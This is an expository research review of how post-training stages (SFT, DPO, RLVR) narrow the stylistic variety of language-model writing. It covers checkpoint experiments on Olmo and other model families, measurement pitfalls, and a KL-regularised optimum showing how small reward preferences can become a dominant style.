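Some of the habits that readers associate with AI can disappear from one version to the next. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) describes AI style as "increasingly fleeting". It reports that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models, although its only source is a post on X. It also cites an experiment in which detectors caught 97% of a model's creative writing before the model was fine-tuned to imitate human style, and 3% afterwards.

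A change like this affects each measurement differently. Suppose an old version averages 8 dashes per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 3 across its stories, and its replacement averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If people average 2, the shift from human writing falls from 6 to 1. The spread also falls by two thirds, which looks like stylistic collapse even though the model has only started using fewer dashes. An attribution classifier trained on the old version might assign the new version's stories to another company. Researchers should record the exact version of each model and repeat the analysis with punctuation removed.

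Changes in content can also alter grammar. Gude and colleagues found that the 2025 models in their news experiment avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements, which made some types of noun phrase less common. They suggest this is because newer models are more careful not to make factual errors. As with their other results, post-training is only one possible cause.

Models remain easy to identify after losing a few conspicuous habits. Russell and colleagues collected stories by human authors and five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for each of 10,272 prompts. A classifier using 144 surface features, 100 of them function-word frequencies, scored 99.6% at identifying which of the six sources wrote each story (macro-F1, which balances missed stories against false matches). The features included length, which is a strong clue because GPT-5.4's stories averaged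 6,651 words and DeepSeek's 2,946. But a neural classifier that read at most 512 tokens of each story scored 99.8%, so length isn't needed to identify the source.

The same models were much harder to tell apart by how they constructed their stories. Using 257 narrative features, such as flashbacks, subplots and whether the narrator states the moral, a classifier scored only 68.4%. The average distance between two models' typical stories was 4.3, compared with 6.6 between a model's typical story and the typical human one. These results, like those from Qiu and colleagues, suggest that models are more alike in content than in wording. The human stories also varied more. Their average distance from their centre was 33.2, compared with 27.4 for the models, though this again compares one model with many writers.

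The narrative features were also more resistant to editing. When the researchers had a model rewrite clichés and other signs of AI writing in 278 Gemini stories, the narrative classifier's score for telling human from AI stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Researchers who study convergence over several years should therefore choose their features in advance and include some that a simple edit or instruction can't easily remove. Function words are a good choice for measuring style because a model can't simply stop using them, as it can with dashes.

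## Finding the training stage at which style narrows

The studies of convergence compared finished chatbots, so they could not show when in training a model's style changed. Finding that out requires the checkpoints between the training stages. The researcher gives every checkpoint the same prompts, generates the same number of texts from each, and measures their spread in the same way. Because the checkpoints share their architecture, size and pretraining, a change in spread from one to the next must come from the training between them, a difference in how the researcher used them, or chance.

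### Comparing stages

The effects of training stages are easiest to compare as ratios of the variance after each stage to the variance before it. Percentages of the base model's variance make later stages look weaker than they are. Suppose the variance of a model's style is 10 before post-training, 4 after SFT, 2 after DPO and 2 after RLVR. SFT removed 60% of the base model's variance and DPO only 20%, but DPO halved the variance that was left, nearly as large a proportional reduction as SFT's. The ratios for the three stages are 0.4, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to the overall ratio of 0.2.

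The ratios show at which stage a model's style narrowed, but not what caused it. DPO acts on a model that SFT has already changed, and might have a different effect on another model. The stages also differ in both data and method. Separating these causes takes extra training runs, such as using one method on two datasets or applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

In an early comparison of stages in 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarise text and found that RLHF gave less variety in wording and meaning than SFT, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025). Kirk's team found no meaningful difference for following general instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). In *Attributing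 Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Laura O'Mahony and colleagues distinguished the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Both studies concerned variety in general, not style.

### Four Olmo checkpoints continue human stories

The most direct evidence about style comes from Li and colleagues, who used the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model. They took 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, 230 workshop stories written to set prompts, and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had each checkpoint continue every opening five times. They used the author's own ending as the human comparison.

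They then embedded every sentence with StyleDistance, which is designed to ignore subject matter. They averaged the embeddings over each continuation to get one style vector per text, and calculated the total variance of these vectors. The table gives their results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, relative to the human endings | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
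| The same, with eight sentences per text | 2.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Variance among five continuations of one opening, relative to the base model | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Distance from the human endings (MMD²) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first row suggests that SFT caused most of the narrowing. DPO then removed about 42% of the remaining variance, and RLVR made little difference. The confidence intervals for SFT (0.82 to 0.86) and DPO (0.47 to 0.50), computed by resampling whole stories, are far apart, so the drop at DPO isn't due to sampling error.

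In the third row, the main drop comes at a different stage, DPO. SFT reduced the variance among the five continuations of the same opening by only 17%, while DPO removed more than half of what was left. In this row, the model is compared only with itself, not with many writers.

To check that the result did not depend on the embedding, Li and colleagues also measured seven surface features, including comma rate, the share of function words and average word length. The RLVR model's variance on these was 0.73 times the human level, and six of the features varied less than in the human endings. This supports the finding that the range of styles is narrow at the end of training. Li and colleagues report no figures for the earlier checkpoints, so this check can't confirm the order in which the changes happened.

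Differences between the three sources also almost disappeared. The largest MMD² between two sources was 0.61 for the human endings and 0.01 for the RLVR model's continuations. The tuned models continued a *New Yorker* story and an amateur one in nearly the same style, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep the story's tone, style and voice. Readers would notice this loss of spread across prompts if they used one chatbot for many purposes.

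Some of the human gap may not come from literary style, though. A single axis accounted for 88.5% of the variance in the map of styles and separated the *New Yorker* from the other two sources. Literary prose could produce this axis, but so could the magazine's punctuation or errors in the archive copies. The comparison also covers only the human endings and the final model, so it doesn't show which stage erased the differences.

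The study also measured subject and emotion, which changed at similar points in training. Human stories alternate between sentences that stay on a subject and sentences that jump to a new one. The unevenness of these jumps fell from 0.104 in the human endings to 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO, then stayed there. The share of emotionally neutral sentences was 29% in the human endings, 13% for the base model, 35% after SFT, 43% after DPO and 45% after RLVR.

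### How much of the drop at SFT is real?

The fall from 6.03 to 0.84 greatly exaggerates the effect of SFT, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the other checkpoints also received an instruction and a chat template. Li and colleagues tested how much this difference mattered by giving the base model the same instruction as plain text. They recalculated all the variances on matched stories, so the figures below can be compared within each row but not with those in the earlier table.

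| Variance relative to human endings | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshop stories | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Adding an instruction, without any training, removed 77% of the base model's variance on the *New Yorker* stories but had almost no effect on the other two sources.

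The base model with the instruction is the fairer baseline. Relative to that baseline, SFT reduced the variance by 26% for both the *New Yorker* and workshop stories but increased it by 44% for StoryStar. Over all of post-training, the variance fell by 47%, 33% and 67%, respectively. These falls are large but much smaller than the 91% in the first table. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of the chat template, which only the tuned models had.

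The base model's *New Yorker* texts also seem to have been unusual in ways that have little to do with style. They averaged 498 words but only about 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. The program split sentences at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a capital letter or an opening quotation mark or bracket, so text with missing or broken punctuation would count as one very long sentence. Every checkpoint was sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which may have made the base model produce garbled text more often than the tuned ones.

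Having few sentences adds noise, as having few words does. The noise variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of sentences. In the eight-sentence analysis, the base model's texts averaged 6.2 sentences and the human endings 54.7, so the noise variance of the base model's style vectors would be about nine times as large. That analysis was meant to correct for this, and it cut the base model's ratio from 6.03 to 2.50. But the correction was probably incomplete, because a text with six sentences can't supply eight.

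By the RLVR stage, total variance had fallen to 9% of its level in the base model, but variance among continuations of the same opening had fallen only to 43% of its base level. By the law of total variance, the variance within openings can't exceed the total. If both figures come from the same texts, variance within openings therefore made up at most about a fifth of the base model's total. At least four fifths was variance between openings, which is nearly five times the entire variance of the human endings. A model that faithfully matched each author's style would vary about as much as the authors do, so some openings probably led the base model to produce garbled text, or a different kind of document, nearly every time.

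There is good evidence that DPO narrowed this model's style, and it is much stronger than the evidence that SFT did. The SFT and DPO checkpoints received identical prompts, and variance fell from SFT to DPO for all three sources, in the comparison using eight sentences per text, and among repeated continuations. Variance rose slightly after RLVR in all of these comparisons, so there is no sign that RLVR narrowed style.

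### Other model families

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other model families, for which they had only the base model and the final tuned model. The table gives each family's variance before and after post-training, relative to the human endings.

| | *New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.41 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 → 0.41 | 0.75 → 1.35 | 0.54 → 0.66 |
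| Gemma 3 12B | 0.47 → 0.09 | 0.67 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.28 |

Variance fell in five of the nine comparisons. Gemma narrowed severely on every source, Qwen narrowed on two of the three, and Llama did not narrow on any. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to cause stylistic collapse automatically, although Llama's rise in variance on the workshop stories could also come from faulty texts.

All of these base models varied less than the human endings, which is another reason to treat Olmo's figure of 6.03 as an oddity of one model on one set of stories rather than as typical of base models. The change of prompt between base and tuned models affects these comparisons too, and without intermediate checkpoints they can't show which training stage caused the narrowing.

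### Variety of meaning in two Olmo lineages

The stage that removes the most variety can also differ within one model family. Karouzos and colleagues followed two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks that included mathematics, programming, summaries and stories.

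| | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In the Think version, nearly all the loss came at SFT, and DPO removed only 11% of what was left. In the Instruct version, the larger drop in percentage points also came at SFT, but DPO removed 37% of what was left, about the same proportion as SFT had removed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model was already so uniform after SFT that DPO had little to remove.

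The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Variety therefore fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after the Think SFT, rose to 62% after the Instruct SFT, and then fell to 39% and 34% in the two later stages of Instruct training.

The likely reason is that the Think model learned from answers by two AI models, while the Instruct model's examples came from a broader range of sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two rounds of SFT also began from different models, and retraining a very uniform model might restore some variety whatever the data. But the result is a good reason not to treat the effect of SFT as a single quantity. If the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model has the same history, the SFT checkpoint in the story experiment also combines two rounds of training that may have had opposite effects.

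Six other checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. On average, they kept 93% of the base model's variety. They gained little in quality, since an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Like the Olmo story results, this suggests that RLVR does little to narrow creative writing, where there is no correct answer for a program to reward. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the last stage of Instruct training removed variety equal to 37% of the base level.

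Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. When they made the Think models skip their reasoning, variety rose slightly for stories but did not recover in general. The narrowing therefore seems to be part of what the models learned in training.

These figures come from an embedding that compares meaning, so they don't measure style. In the Think model's stories, the score for variety in wording rose over all of post-training, while variety in meaning fell. In the last stage of Think training, variety in meaning rose on most tasks, while variety in wording fell on nearly all of them. A researcher can't infer from either score when style collapsed.

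### A study that found no significant effect

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* concludes the opposite, that post-training is not the source of the "AI voice". It bases this on the comparison described earlier, of 24 conspicuous features in four base models and their tuned versions. The changes in the average ratio ran from −14% for Llama 3.1 8B (p = 0.89) to +1,194% for OLMo 1B (p = 0.26), and none was statistically significant.

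A twelvefold increase with a p-value of 0.26 is a sign that the comparison has very little power. To see how this can happen, suppose that tuning raises one feature's ratio by $D$ and leaves the other 23 unchanged. The average change is $D/24$. The standard deviation of the 24 changes is $D/\sqrt{24}$, so the standard error of their average is

$$\frac{D/\sqrt{24}}{\sqrt{24}} = \frac{D}{24}.$$

The average change is exactly one standard error, whatever the value of $D$, so a paired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.33 whether the feature became twice as common or a million times as common. OLMo is close to this extreme case, since Markdown headers account for most of its average. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios would stop one feature from dominating the average.

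A simpler count from the same study suggests the opposite. The number of features that differed from the human corpus by more than 10% rose in all four pairs: from 18 to 22 for OLMo, from 20 to 22 for both Llama models, and from 17 to 18 for Mistral. Four pairs are too few to settle the question, and the Mistral pair compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one. Still, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that tuning has no effect.

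The study's alternative explanation, that the AI voice comes largely from the kind of text people request, still deserves some weight. All 15 prompts asked for formal analysis of subjects such as remote work or cryptocurrency, and anyone answering them would use more headings than an average document in a corpus of web pages, books and code. In the Olmo experiment, an instruction alone could also change a base model's style a great deal, at least on *New Yorker* stories. This is a reason to give both models the same instruction and to compare them with human writing of the same kind.

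*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used a design closer to this. It had base and tuned models continue the same human-written passages at the same length, then measured how much of each continuation matched existing human writing word for word. In every domain, the human continuations overlapped most, followed by the base models' and then the tuned models'. Because the passage, model family and length were the same, this is better evidence that post-training moves a model away from human writing.

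Both studies measure only shifts in average style, so neither can confirm or rule out stylistic collapse. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* generated 1,000 texts per model from 15 prompts, which would be enough to calculate each feature's spread as well as its average.

### Was the lost variety mostly error?

Some of the variety in a base model's output consists of mistakes, which few people would want to keep. Shypula and colleagues argue that variety has limited practical value unless the outputs are also good. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts.

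The programming tasks described the input but left the program's purpose open. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result, and two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any input. For stories, an AI judge scored quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and the distance between two stories with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ was

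$$d = q_1 q_2 (1 - s).$$

Suppose two stories by a base model each have a quality of 0.5 and their similarity to each other is 0.3, while two by a tuned model each have a quality of 0.9 and their similarity is 0.6. The distance is 0.175 for the base model and 0.324 for the tuned one, so the tuned model scores higher even though its stories are more alike.

In the experiment by Shypula and colleagues, preference-tuned models wrote less varied stories than the SFT or base models by measures that ignored quality, but more varied stories by measures that counted it. Preference tuning also made programs more varied when the measure required them to work. Among valid programs alone, however, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. The good outputs had become more alike, but there were many more of them.

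The two results are useful for different purposes. A tuned model may give more usable variety to someone who asks for 32 stories and keeps the good ones, but a test of whether the model's range has narrowed should compare only the acceptable outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the loss of variety remained among correct answers alone for six tasks with checkable answers. The share was 83% on a test of following instructions such as word limits, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test, and less than 10% on another. Errors can therefore explain between 17% and more than 90% of the loss, depending on the task.

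For style, it is hard to decide what counts as an error. An AI judge may give higher scores to the polished style of a tuned model. A filter based on those scores would remove unusual voices along with bad writing and make the base model look narrower than it is. A safer filter would reject only defects that are not a matter of taste, such as repetition loops, unpunctuated text and passages that turn into another kind of document. Applying it to the base model's *New Yorker* continuations would show how much of the variance of 6.03 remains.

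Models can also be too varied after post-training. Skobelev and colleagues studied four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, which they call base models. They measured the chance $C$ that two answers to one prompt would be the same, which is 1 minus the Simpson index. They then divided the model's $C$ by the human $C$. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion. For programs, which are almost never identical, they used the average structural similarity instead of $C$.

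When the models answered opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups, three of the four were too uniform, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. When they wrote programs, both Gemma models were too uniform but both Qwen models were too varied. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the typical ratios came within 10% of 1, and with enough human programs the models moved towards the human level from both directions. Small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level, as with one Qwen model that began close to it on a US survey and reached a ratio of 2.22 before recovering.

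They also proved a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's, then

$$\lvert C(p) - C(q) \rvert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than the true distribution would. If KL is 0.01, for example, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns the distribution of its examples almost perfectly must therefore reproduce their variety as well.

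SFT thus has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. It should push the model towards the variety of the training answers, which is greater when thousands of people wrote them than when one chatbot did. This fits the difference between the two rounds of SFT in Olmo 3. But the experiments concerned survey answers and the structure of programs, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a measure of style.

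Training on human examples may also restore only some kinds of variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained models on teaching texts written by people. Post-training generally did little to make the teaching more varied, except for SFT on essay feedback. Even then, the model used fewer different words than people did and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often.

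Error is a good explanation for part of the narrowing in Olmo's stories, but probably not for all of it. The fall from 6.03 towards 1 on the *New Yorker* stories could mostly be the correction of errors. When the base model was given an instruction, however, its variance was already at or below that of the human endings on all three sources, and post-training still reduced it to between a third and about half of the human level. A variance that low might still be normal for one person, because the human endings came from many authors.

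## Testing whether the reward signal causes the narrowing

In the Olmo story experiment, stylistic variety fell most clearly at DPO, the stage that trains on preferences. The preferences may have caused this, but DPO could also narrow a model's style for other reasons. For example, if one or two AI models wrote all the preferred responses in the dataset, the model in training would probably pick up their style even if the judges had chosen them only for accuracy.

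To attribute the narrowing to the reward signal, a researcher needs evidence that it gives some styles higher scores than others when the content is equally good, and that this difference in scores reduces stylistic variety during training.

### How a slight preference becomes a dominant style

Preference tuning tries to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to a prompt, and $\pi(y)$ is the new model's, the quantity to maximise is

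$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the starting model, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

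where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In theory DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose the starting model writes in two styles equally often, and one earns 0.2 more reward. At the optimum, that style is $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times as common as the other. The last column of the table uses the same calculation as the Vendi score.

| $\beta$ | Odds for the favoured style | Its share of the texts | Effective number of styles |
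|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 1.09 |

In the usual reward model, a lead of 0.2 means that judges pick the favoured style 55% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the language model would also use that style 55% of the time. Any lower $\beta$ exaggerates the preference, so a 55–45 split among the judges can lead the language model to use the favoured style almost every time, even if the judges don't dislike the other style.

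The penalty is the only term in this formula that preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximising reward without it inevitably makes the model's distribution collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, a pressure the penalty opposes but does not remove. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a style can keep a probability above zero and still appear only once in a million texts, which for practical purposes means it has disappeared.

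The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts less spread among repeated answers to the same prompt. Spread across prompts depends on whether the reward model favours the same style for all of them. If it favoured formal prose in cover letters and slang in jokes, the answers to any one prompt would become more alike, but cover letters could become less like jokes.

### When the optimum is narrow and when it isn't

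GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum can be varied or narrow with either direction of the KL divergence, depending mainly on $\beta$, the differences in reward and the starting probabilities. Researchers often blame narrowing on the direction because they expect the usual "reverse" KL to settle on one kind of answer and "forward" KL to cover them all, but the paper showed that this intuition doesn't carry over to language models.

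With common settings, the optimum is often extremely narrow. For example, with a $\beta$ of 0.001 and a reward difference of 0.1, one of two responses that were equally likely before training becomes about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Real training stops long before reaching this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Still, it implies that a loss of variety can result from successful training rather than from a fault in it.

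The effect of a reward on style depends on the model's starting probabilities. Suppose a model writes plainly 90% of the time and ornately 10% of the time, and the ornate style gets 0.2 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum is 55% plain and 45% ornate, which is more varied than the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it is 14% plain and 86% ornate. Preference tuning can therefore widen a model's range of styles before narrowing it, so finding no narrowing doesn't show that the reward didn't favor a style.

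Rewards for correct answers behave differently. If two responses earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of $\beta$. RLVR therefore doesn't directly favor a terse correct solution over a chatty one, but it can favor a style indirectly if that style is correct more often. Suppose the model uses both styles equally often, and terse solutions are right 80% of the time and chatty ones 60%. Removing all the wrong answers then leaves 57% terse and 43% chatty. Lowering $\beta$ can't push the terse share above 57%, whereas with a reward model there is no such ceiling.

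This is a reason to expect RLVR to narrow style less than preference tuning does, in line with the Olmo results. Training can narrow outputs more than the theory predicts, though. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs, at several values of $\beta$, ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the model hardly ever said 2 to begin with, the training process itself must have removed some of the variety.

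### Do judges prefer typical text?

The most general evidence of a bias in preference data comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people prefer familiar, easy-to-process text, and call this typicality bias. They tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then calculated each response's probability under a base model.

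Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. When a response's lead in probability rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model. In a second test, on four other preference datasets and five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 rather than people made the judgements in one of those datasets.

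To work out the consequences, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good responses, the exponent has the same effect as a lower sampling temperature, making common responses more common. The estimates of $\alpha$ are 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7, which would narrow the responses drastically.

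But that number mixes two scales. They estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the exponent would be $1 + 0.57/(200 \times 0.1)$, or about 1.03, which would hardly sharpen the distribution.

The bias could still favor one style over another. Suppose a base model writes plainly and ornately equally often, but the tokens in its plain texts have a log probability that is 0.35 higher on average. Plain texts then get an extra reward of 0.57 × 0.35 ≈ 0.2, which raises their share to the 88% in the earlier table. A researcher could quite easily measure whether real styles differ this much in predictability when the content is the same.

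The data have a weakness too, because the pairs had equal ratings for correctness but the more typical response may also have been clearer or more complete, which are good reasons to prefer it. Probability also depends on both content and style, which are hard to separate. In one of their examples, a tuned model wrote three stories from the opening "Without a goodbye", and all three continue with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving a cold side of the bed. The name and the event are content and the short declarative sentences are style, but a typicality bias would favour both.

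### Which features do reward models favour?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead tested specific features by changing one and holding the rest as constant as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature. It then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature, so that both versions compared were rewrites. Four reward models and three AI judges chose between the two versions, and three people judged each pair.

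The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, rising to more than half for jargon and for vagueness. Lists were the exception, because people chose them nearly as often as the reward models did, so a reward model that matched human preferences more accurately would still push a chatbot towards lists.

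Some of these preferences were already in the training data. In 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.18, close to the advantage in the two-style example.

Lists, length and jargon are mostly matters of style, while flattery and vagueness are mostly matters of content. The experiment is good evidence that reward models have stylistic preferences that their users didn't intend. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model on the rewards, so they didn't test whether these preferences make its writing less varied.

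### Overused words

Something similar may explain the words that readers associate with chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. In the tuned version, "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and used all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

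They then tested whether people prefer text with more of the overused words. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, discarded any with notorious words such as "delve", and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After they excluded careless participants, the rest chose the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

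Under the model's assumptions, a preference this small could be enough to cause the narrowing. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096, which at the optimum would give the favoured version a 72% share with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an 87% share with $\beta$ at 0.05.

But the preference is uncertain. The test that found it significant (p < 0.01) treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives an average of 0.524, which they report as highly significant ($z$ = 33.2). That $z$ compares the average with zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the wordier version. The average should instead be compared with 0.5, the value expected if people had no preference. These figures imply a standard error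 of 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The pattern wasn't uniform either. When the favoured version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

A follow-up is closer to traditional stylometry, because the largest changes it found were in function words. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, compared base models, tuned models and people on 42,000 abstracts in six model families. They counted how many 50-token windows contained each word, and calculated how far the tuned model's overuse exceeded any already present in its base model. The highest scores went to "to" before a verb, "these" and "this".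 They attribute the increases to preference learning, but they compared only a base and a final model in each family, so SFT could equally well have caused them. Both studies measured shifts in average word use, but not how much word use varies from text to text.

### Can annotators pass on their own English?

A reward signal could also carry the habits of the people who supplied it. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for traces of Nigerian English in Meta's Llama models. Remotasks, a major annotation platform, cut off its workers in Nigeria in March 2024. Llama 2 was released before then and Llama 3.1 a few months after, so Nigerian annotators may have worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1. Chooi compared how often pairs of adjacent words occurred in each model's answers and in two human corpora, using a distance that runs from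 0 to 1.

| | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Both tuned models moved away from both the Nigerian and US English corpora, although Chooi concludes that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 moved away from Nigerian English slightly less than from US English, by 0.0033, while Llama 3.1 moved away from Nigerian English slightly more, by 0.0016.

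The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which fits the formality of written Nigerian English. But formal SFT examples could explain this just as well, and Chooi acknowledges that the two models' SFT data may have differed. The claim that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 is also an inference, based on Meta's likely use of the company behind Remotasks. The word "delve", which started much of this discussion, appeared only 7 times in the tuned Llama 2's answers and 12 times in the tuned Llama 3.1's. Unlike much of the work on preference data, the study examines style, but it is weak evidence that annotators passed their own style on to the model.

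### Elias and the lighthouse

Language models asked for a story often write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, which is a habit of content rather than style. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Li and colleagues describe the finding more specifically, saying that Hamilton and Mimno traced recurring names, settings and professions to preference data and not to the pretraining corpus.

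This shows that a few thousand documents in post-training can visibly change what a model writes. It doesn't show that anyone preferred Elias to other names. Testing that would require counting how often each element appears in the preferred and rejected stories. If lighthouses were equally common in both, for example, the reward signal would not have favored them. A researcher could make a similar comparison for style by computing function-word profiles or style embeddings for the preferred and rejected responses in a public dataset such as Olmo's, then checking both whether their averages differ and whether the preferred responses vary less.

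### Rival explanations

Several other causes could produce the same narrowing, and more than one may be at work in the same model.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The reward favours certain styles | The model moves towards the styles that score highest, and a different reward model takes it somewhere else |
| A few AI models wrote the example answers | The model's texts resemble those examples and vary about as much as they do |
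| The chat template | Much of the variety returns when the same model gets a bare prompt |
| Rewards for correct answers | Style narrows mainly on tasks with checkable answers, towards styles that get more of them right |
| The training process itself | Style narrows even when every response earns the same reward, and repeated runs may settle on different styles |

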